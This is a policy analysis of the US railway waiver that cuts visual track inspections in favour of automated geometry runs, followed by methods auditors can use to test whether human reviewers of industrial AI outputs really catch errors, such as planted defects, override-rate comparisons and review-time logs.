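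The effect of the limits also depends heavily on how a railway groups its lines, and the regulator lets the railway propose the grouping. A group with fewer than 1,000 tested miles exceeds the limit of 0.1 serious defects per 100 miles if it has even one. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, so with one run a month an average group exceeds the limit at its first serious defect. CSX put 40 subdivisions with about 4,500 miles into one group, which can have four serious defects without exceeding the limit. BNSF divided almost 24,000 miles into two groups, and an average group could have 11.

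Testing the same track again also loosens the limit, because the rate is per mile tested. CSX measured 26,730 miles in April 2026. If all were on the lines it had chosen for the waiver, it measured each mile about six times, and the limit would have allowed 26 serious defects that month. The regulator may accept this because more frequent measurement is good for safety. But the average of a large group can more easily mask a bad stretch. If a large group exceeds a limit, though, the railway has to bring back the second weekly inspection on all of it, which gives the railway a strong reason to keep the average low.

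### What geometry systems cannot see

Gordon's main argument for the waiver was that repeated measurements can show a rail moving slowly towards the limit before an inspector could see a defect. Fewer visual inspections would also expose fewer employees to traffic and free up track for trains. On the lines in the earlier tests and waivers, geometry defects fell from 3.08 per 100 miles before the programmes to 0.24 over their life. The industry average before the programmes was 5.91. Norfolk Southern (2025) supported the petition based on its own tests, and BNSF reported "substantial improvements" on the three territories under its waiver (Federal Register, 2025).

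The large fall from 3.08 to 0.24 is quite good evidence that a railway that measures its track often and repairs what it finds will have better track geometry. It is weak evidence for cutting visual inspections, because the railways that cut them were measuring more at the same time, and the figure includes only the kind of defect the new system measures.

The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, or BMWED, represents the people who build and maintain the track. It wants railways to run the machines more often, in addition to the existing visual inspections. But it objects that a geometry system cannot assess ties, fasteners, joints, switches, ballast or drainage, and does not look for washouts or objects on the line. The union says 74% of defects can be detected only by a person. Another rail union, SMART-TD (2025), quotes a similar figure from BMWED's president, but as a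 share of defect types, of which inspectors learn to find 27. A share of types doesn't show how common or dangerous each type is.

The railways accept part of this. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) lists vegetation, frogs and turnouts among the things people inspect best. In a letter opposing the waiver, Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board, which goes further. After the 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train at Joplin, Montana, the board concluded that automated inspection should not replace an inspector who physically examines the track.

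How fast the other defects develop remains in dispute. Gordon justified two visual inspections a month by arguing that the conditions a geometry system misses grow more slowly. If a tie takes years to rot, a few days' delay in inspecting it matters little. But a washout can happen overnight, and a joint bar, which holds two rails together, can crack between inspections. Railways also inspect after severe weather, a form of triggered review that should catch some washouts. Neither Gordon nor the union gives growth rates for different types of defect. With those rates, the regulator could have based the interval on the fastest-growing dangerous defect that only people can find.

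In The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the union's president and safety director also argue that inspectors who often travel the same track come to know it closely and so notice subtle changes. An inspector who sees the line half as often may do each inspection less well, and the same argument would apply to people who review AI outputs. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the union has an interest in preserving its members' work, just as the railways have an interest in cutting costs. The worry is still reasonable, because research on pilots found that recent practice mattered more than long experience.

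### The start of the waiver and the first reports

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern territory on 5 April. BMWED received confirmation that both had reduced visual inspections under the waiver to one a week. CSX gave 1 July as its start date, for lines that include most of the busy corridor along Interstate 95. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in April, none of them geometry defects, while its automated systems found 60 geometry defects. Norfolk Southern followed on 2 August.

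CSX also told the union that when inspectors went to verify the automated findings, they could not find 33% of the defects. Some of these were probably false alarms. Others may have been real faults that appear only under the weight of a train, in which case the inspector was wrong. The waiver appears to count all of these defects anyway, because only a review of the data can remove them. This makes the limit stricter and keeps a hasty field check from lowering the rate.

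The first monthly reports went to the regulator's public docket in spring. The union tallied them as follows, together with the records that Union Pacific and BNSF had filed before they started.

| | Defects found by inspectors | Defects found by automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645, of which 16 geometry | 35 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | 90 |
| BNSF, both territories, before the waiver | 7,142, of which 156 geometry | 719 |
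| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |

*AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a letter to Congress from the union BMWED, gives first-month totals of 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines, but the figures in the table add up to about 3,170 and 247. The union does not explain the difference, so its ratios of eight or sixteen to one are rough. In both sets of figures, people found more defects than machines did.

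The union's letter also lists several warning signs. BNSF left more than 1,000 miles unmeasured in the first month and Union Pacific more than 100, although the waiver is conditional on monthly measurement. Three of Union Pacific's ten groups exceeded the limit for serious defects, though the groups were small enough that one such defect in each would have been enough. Three trains derailed on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month, but the letter doesn't give the causes or the usual number of derailments on those lines. BNSF's report contained no derailment data.

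Before the waiver, the railways had relied on a much more favourable ratio. Gordon cited a court ruling saying the regulator had found that BNSF's automated inspections identified 200 defects for every one that people found. The Hill gives a similar comparison from two years of tests, with 0.01 defects found per 100 miles under manual inspection and 4.54 where a railway combined the technology with fewer visual inspections.

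Both sides can be roughly right, because they are counting different things. CSX's inspectors found 0.44 defects per 100 miles inspected in April, so a rate of 0.01 can hardly include every kind of defect and probably covers only geometry. Automated systems do find more geometry defects than inspectors, by 60 to zero at CSX. If everything the automated systems found was a geometry defect, they also found about five times as many as inspectors at BNSF and twice as many at Union Pacific before the waiver, far below a ratio of 200 to one. Across all kinds of defect, people find far more, and about 98% of the defects BNSF's inspectors found were not geometry defects. Neither ratio shows how many inspections are needed.

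The union emphasizes cases in which inspectors found a defect after the automated system had passed over the same track. Some of these may be real misses. Others may be defects the system cannot detect, such as broken fasteners, or geometry defects that developed after the run. Sorting the cases by defect type and time since the last run would resolve much of this uncertainty. The union complains that the railways filed logs and lists of defects instead of the full measurements, which outsiders need to check whether a defect was already detectable during the run.

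In June, the head of the railways' association told a Senate subcommittee that data should guide policy rather than "prescriptive, legacy regulations", according to the union's letter. The railways' public defence had changed little by autumn. Norfolk Southern, in a statement quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), called the technology proven and said it identifies hazards that visual inspection might miss. The union agrees, but this doesn't show what happens to the other defects when people look for them half as often.

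### What the data can show about fewer inspections

Union Pacific's inspectors found about 610 defects in the first month of the waiver, compared with 645 before it. The count would be expected to stay about the same whether or not the change is safe. If new defects keep appearing at the same rate, inspectors who come half as often will find about twice as many per visit and the same number per month, but each defect will have been there longer on average. At an average of 1.75 extra days each, 610 defects add up to nearly 1,100 more days of defective track in a month. If inspectors find only half of the defects present on any visit, the average wait before a defect is found rises from about 5 days to over 10, and the added time is three times as large.

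Whether those days matter depends on the type of defect, since a missing bolt may be harmless for a week but a broken rail is not. The reports must give each defect's type but need not give its age, so the regulator would have to estimate the delay from the dates of the previous inspections. It could then check whether inspectors are finding dangerous types of defect at a later stage than before.

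Derailments are the main concern, and railways must report any on a waiver line to the regulator within 24 hours, but they are too rare to show quickly whether fewer inspections are safe. Suppose a railway's waiver lines would normally have ten derailments a year caused by bad track, and that fewer inspections raise this to 13. Even at the normal rate, 13 or more would occur by chance in about one year in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase statistically, the test would have to cover enough track, or run for long enough, that about 75 derailments would be expected at the normal rate. A first year with no clear rise in derailments would therefore be poor evidence that the change was safe.

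People could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the opposite result, as derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show. Norfolk Southern's line there came under the waiver on 2 August, and trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October. But the railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the automated runs only to supplement them. If so, fewer inspections cannot have caused either derailment. Two other derailments had happened on the same stretch earlier in the year.

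The regulator applied the same logic to good results. It requires each railway to report how far it has reduced its inspections, and data from a railway that has not reduced them cannot count as evidence that doing so is safe. Railways must also record the reason for each inspection where practicable, so that analysts can exclude extra visits, such as those made in hot weather. This avoids the main fault of the earlier tests. Without such records, a plant that formally moved from weekly to monthly reviews would collect a year of misleadingly good results if a worried engineer kept checking parts every Friday.

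The Federal Railroad Administration was equally strict about evidence for the benefits the railways had promised. A railway that wants to prove earlier detection, fewer injuries or better efficiency must propose a measure for it and report the data every month. For injuries, the measure must connect visual inspections with injuries to inspectors, so a fall in injuries among train crews would not count. CSX declined to collect any of this data, so even if its lines prove safe under the waiver, they will not help to show that the waiver brings the promised benefits.

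The waiver has no comparison group. Since the union and the railways both want more automated runs, the useful comparison is between similar lines that all have monthly automated runs but get either one or two visual inspections a week. The waiver does not require railways to keep the second inspection on some lines for comparison. The Altoona line could serve as an unplanned example, but railways choose where to cut inspections and may well choose their best track first. A factory can run such a test more easily by picking half of its production lines at random, reviewing those less often for a year, and having the same independent team inspect parts from both halves.

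### The attempt to restore two inspections a week

Congress could end the experiment before the regulator has enough data to judge it. In May 2026, the House transportation committee considered a five-year transport bill, and Representative Dina Titus proposed writing the old inspection frequency into law. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require visual inspections twice a week, at least a day apart, on all main line track of Class 3 or above. It would also set minimum frequencies for automated runs, but lower ones than the waiver does. A busy Class 4 line would need four runs a year instead of twelve.

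The amendment would also forbid the government to waive a safety rule unless the alternative method detects every condition the regulations define as unsafe. No geometry system could pass this test, however accurate. Visual inspection would probably fail it too, since people overlook small changes in geometry. Testing the methods together would make more sense, because each can detect some conditions the other misses.

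The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) recorded a vote of 35 to 31 in favour of the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026), five Republicans supported it, as did every Democrat except the party's senior member, Rick Larsen, who kept to an agreement between the committee's leaders. The year before, however, Larsen and Titus had objected to the railways' plan in a letter to the transport secretary, arguing that neither fewer visual inspections nor a three-day wait to deal with known defects was in the public interest. The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, voted against the amendment and praised automated inspection for finding problems that the naked eye cannot see.

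Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote on 6 November that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to do so in the few working days before the new Congress. Lawmakers had instead extended the existing transport law to 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Larsen is expected to chair the committee from January and wants to start from the old bill, so the requirement could return in 2027. Union Pacific will complete its first year under the waiver at the end of March.

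## How auditors can test whether review works

Under the railway waiver, the regulator receives monthly figures on what the machines and the inspectors found. An auditor who visits a factory usually gets much less, perhaps a written procedure and a folder of signed review forms. These help show whether the plant has a procedure for reviewing its AI system's outputs and whether people followed it, but not whether the reviews catch errors.

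To answer the first question, the auditor reads the procedure, which should name the reviewer, the interval, the sampling method and the response to a bad finding. To answer the second, the auditor can pick ten past reviews at random and trace each one through the timestamps, the list of sampled parts and the reviewer's training record. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, so the auditor should check that the list includes parts the model accepted.

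Answering the third question requires parts whose true condition the auditor knows from another source. The auditor can plant known errors, have a laboratory re-examine parts that the reviewers have already judged, or trace customer returns to the reviews that passed them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which somebody questions the evidence. Both kinds produce the same form, so signatures can't replace these tests.

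A long clean record doesn't show that review works, because the reviewers may be missing errors. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, anyone who claims that a task needs no review should have about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate they could accept. Suppose a plant has reviewed 373 accepted parts a week for a year without finding an error. Its 19,396 clean verdicts would put the model's error rate below about 0.015% if the reviewers caught every error. If they catch only 5% of the errors they see, the same record is compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or about 30 bad parts a day on a line that makes 10,000.

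### Checklists and experiments

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how to test for it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect testing methods to fall between a simple checklist and a full experiment.

Their sample checklist covers whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to over-trust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can go through such a list quickly, but a company can satisfy it without overseeing anything effectively. The list also has no natural end, because one could always add items about the overseer's skills or shift length. It is unclear how often to repeat the assessment, or whether signs of non-compliance should trigger it.

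In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare different screen or job designs. Such experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require money and people who know how to run them. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and the test may need to be repeated after a model update or a change of staff.

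Langer and colleagues add that some requirements are hard to test by any method. Definitions of fairness conflict, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a person is "aware" of automation bias. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify in hindsight whatever it did.

Most of these difficulties are smaller in a factory. A laboratory can cut open a solder joint to check for a void. The same few people judge the same kinds of part every week, so the results only need to hold for that plant. Auditors can turn the plant's periodic review into an experiment just by adding known errors.

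Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. For a plant, that seems the wrong trigger, because a checklist can have every box ticked and still not show how many cracked parts the reviewers catch. It makes more sense to use a checklist for the first two questions and always run an experiment for the third.

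Recent guidance still consists largely of questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a long list of questions about hiring systems, including whether more than one person oversees each case. A plant could truthfully answer yes to that question even if the second person signs whatever the first one signed.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may go further. The German standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 for comment until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on retrospective review, on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and on "Testing for automation bias". If the enquiry on the draft is positive, the European standards bodies can skip the usual formal vote (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

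### What two authorities ask for

Two public bodies have published advice that an auditor could use. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a non-binding guide to Article 14. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has a section called *Human review* in its audit toolkit. The ICO wrote the toolkit for automated decisions that affect people's rights, such as refusing a loan, rather than for industrial safety.

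| | AESIA's guide | ICO's toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The action the system proposed and the one the person finally took | Each override, with the reviewer's reasons |
| Sampling | No rule | Sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance |
| Test of the reviewers | "Forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs | Optional "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives misleading information |
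| Conditions for reviewers | Training, with an evaluation of what people learned | Suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload, and independence |

The ICO's toolkit is more useful than AESIA's guidance for checking a periodic review because it calls for a sample size and a tolerance, although it was written for data protection rather than industrial safety. AESIA's guidance has a better test of whether reviewers catch errors. In its example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose.

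But AESIA lists 32 documents that can help show compliance, and none is the result of a forced-error test. The closest is a manual describing the function. A company could therefore have all 32 without knowing whether its doctors had noticed the wrong dose.

### Planting known errors

American regulators require tests with known errors in fields besides airport screening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know.

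A forensic laboratory in Houston may be the closest model for a plant. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory submits invented cases to its own analysts, in addition to the annual tests it needs for accreditation. Before starting, the laboratory studied how evidence reached each section so that the invented cases would look real.

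On the parts line, an auditor and a process expert would choose the defects and have a laboratory confirm them. The auditor would give the defective parts ordinary serial numbers, show the model's verdict as "accept" wherever reviewers normally see it, and slip four of these parts into each weekly sample of 373. At about 1% of the sample, they would be too rare to make reviewers expect defects. Collecting 60 results would take 15 weeks.

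AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real errors. That is a good rule where a person's approval releases the part. The danger is smaller in a periodic review, where the reviewer's verdict on a planted part need not release anything. Someone still has to count the planted parts and remove them all afterwards, so that a cracked brake part, for example, doesn't return to the production line.

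Suppose the reviewers catch all 60. If their true catch rate were c, the chance of this would be c^60. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of c at which that chance is 5%:

c = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951

The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least about 95%. If the reviewers had missed one planted error, that lower bound would fall to about 92%. To support a claim of at least 99% at the same confidence level, they would have to catch all 299 of 299 planted errors.

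The bound applies to the reviewers as a group and to the mix of errors planted. If four reviewers had 15 errors each, the bound for any one reviewer is only 82%. If the 60 errors were split evenly among six types, the bound for any one type is only 74%. If all 60 were photographs of the same crack, they would be closer to one test than to 60.

Planted errors don't show how often reviewers miss errors of other kinds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this problem in software security by dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors it misses. Suppose reviewers miss 5% of the planted defects, but a laboratory re-examines parts they have judged and finds they missed 6 of the model's 20 real errors, or 30%. The ratio is six, so the planted errors were far too easy or of the wrong kind. Twenty real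 errors give only a rough figure, but chance is unlikely to explain a ratio this high.

The catch rate is easy to inflate, most simply by planting obvious defects. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors into scientific papers, and nearly every AI reviewer tested found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The same is probably true of people. Reviewers can also raise the catch rate by rejecting everything doubtful, so the auditor has to report false alarms alongside it. A supervisor can raise it after the test by claiming that the planted parts people missed were unfair and striking them out. To prevent this, the list of planted parts can be agreed and sealed before the test.

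Reviewers who know about a test can prepare for it. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure ordinary samples only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments before running a test sample. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may inflate measured accuracy. A plant should tell reviewers that it inserts deliberate errors into the outputs they check, without saying when.

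### Overrides and the model's error rate

Auditors can do a simpler check by comparing the model's error rate with the reviewers' override rate, figures that many plants already have. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of its outputs and reviewers override 0.1% of the outputs they examine. In 10,000 reviewed outputs, there are about 200 errors and ten overrides. Even if every override was right, the reviewers corrected only ten of the 200 errors, or 5%.

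The 2% is usually an estimate. If a laboratory re-examined 500 random outputs and found ten wrong, the true error rate probably lies between 1% and 3.6%. Even if it is 1%, the reviewers corrected at most a tenth of the errors. Ghanem draws the same conclusion about the extreme case, arguing that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs, regardless of the written procedure.

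An override rate of 2% would not show that the reviewers had found the errors. All 200 overrides could be of correct outputs, which the Siemens workers also sometimes overruled. The auditor therefore needs a laboratory to check some of the overrides too.

One published audit shows why auditors need to know the system's error rate. VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), comments that this raises questions about whether the officers judged for themselves. That concern is reasonable, but the 95% figure alone isn't enough to resolve it. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers might have corrected all of its errors or none.

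A manager can game this indicator by telling reviewers to override about 2% of outputs, which they can do harmlessly by rejecting borderline parts. The ICO's log of reasons helps a little, because 40 overrides with the same pasted explanation look suspicious. The indicator can also mislead unintentionally if the plant calculates the model's error rate from the reviewers' own overrides, because the error rate then always matches the override rate and the reviewers appear to catch every error. Someone other than the reviewers therefore has to measure the error rate.

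### Time, order and delay

**Review time** can reveal an inadequate review. At ten seconds a part, a sample of 373 takes about an hour. If the log shows that a reviewer finished in 12 minutes, they spent an average of less than two seconds on each part. Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the time available and monitoring the queue length. A median can hide a rush at the end of the shift, so the auditor should also check the slowest and fastest hours. Long review times are weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a picture on the screen and walk away.

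**Judgements recorded before the AI's answer appears** show whether the reviewer had an independent opinion. Auditors can measure the share of reviews with such a record, and Ghanem adds the rate of disagreement with the machine. Reviewers can get around this check by entering "accept" every time and changing it after seeing the model's verdict. They may also know the verdict beforehand from a label or from the bin the part came in. The software should lock the first entry and store the second separately.

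If reviewers record an answer both before and after seeing the model's verdict, an auditor can measure automation bias quite directly. When a reviewer first rejects a planted defect, then changes the answer after seeing the model's "accept", the model's verdict very probably caused the miss. The ICO's mystery shopping deliberately puts reviewers under similar pressure.

**Overdue reviews** are easy to count. In the earlier example, weekly reviews let about 390 bad parts through per fault, and skipping every second review raises that to about 770. But a plant can avoid an overdue review by moving the due date, or by finishing on time with a sample of only 50. Triggered reviews are the easiest to miss, because a review that nobody opened never becomes overdue. The auditor can find these missing reviews by comparing the review log with the maintenance log and the model's version history.

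**Time from finding to correction** has several parts. Pistillo and colleagues, writing about AI developers, separate the delays before an alarm, from alarm to review, and from review to remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A plant can have the same problem over days. If reviewers find the lighting fault on Friday and the plant doesn't hold shipments until Monday, 300 more bad parts may have left.

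The auditor should time the hold on suspect parts separately from the repair of the model. Plants can shorten the recorded time by closing a finding as soon as somebody opens a repair ticket, or by starting the clock late, as the railway waiver allows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording whether people found each defect during review, after review but before use, or after use, which is harder to manipulate. Customers control some of the entries in the last group because they decide when to complain.

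### Who should audit

Line management has the best access. A production manager knows which shift is short of people, can check the figures every week and can act on them the same day. But each finding also reduces the manager's output. EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. The experiment wasn't about inspection, but a manager with a shipment due faces much the same conflict. Line managers should see the indicators, but they should not choose the planted errors or decide which results count.

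An independent internal function, such as a corporate quality department, is in the best position to run blind tests because it knows what an ordinary sample looks like and can add planted parts all year without a visit that staff would notice. Ghanem cites IEEE 1012, a standard on verifying systems and software, which calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. In a plant, this would mean that the auditors choose their own methods, don't report to the plant manager, and don't depend on that manager for their budget. Many quality departments would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. They also work for the same company as the plant, and its executives don't welcome a result that forces a recall either.

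A certification body is further removed and can compare plants. EDPS argues that human oversight needs regular external audits, covering how far people depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the company's culture allows them to disagree. But the company normally pays the certifier and knows when the visit will be. A two-day visit is long enough to read procedures and trace records, but not to plant 60 errors at a realistic rate. Certifiers also get used to their clients. EDPS mentions the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for term limits or rotation, which would help, although a new auditor has to learn the process from the beginning.

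A regulator has no commercial tie to the plant and can compel it to hand over records and stop using a system. But it visits rarely, and its inspectors may know little about the castings or the model. The prospect of a penalty also gives people a reason to hide weak results, including those from internal tests. A regulator could reduce that incentive by imposing heavier penalties on plants that don't test, or don't act on what they find, than on plants that report a low catch rate and correct it.

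For most plants, the internal function should probably run the blind tests, and an outsider should check them. The outsider can choose some of the defects, keep a copy of the sealed list and send a few of the reviewed parts to another laboratory. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be independent in all three ways and still share blind spots if they use the same AI model. A certifier who checks the plant's images with software built on the plant's own model may repeat that model's mistakes.

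### Few published results

Published audits of how well people review industrial AI seem to be very rare. VioGén is a police system, and the Purolea letter concerns documents that the company had not reviewed. *LAAF* finds more generally that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions. The monthly railway reports are unusually open, but they compare inspectors with measuring systems and don't measure how many of the systems' errors a reviewer catches.

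One reason is that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities have had little occasion to inspect plants for compliance. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), contracts will settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A carmaker that buys brake castings could require its supplier to accept 15 planted parts a quarter and share the results. The carmaker would then know the catch rate, but neither company would have much reason to publish it.
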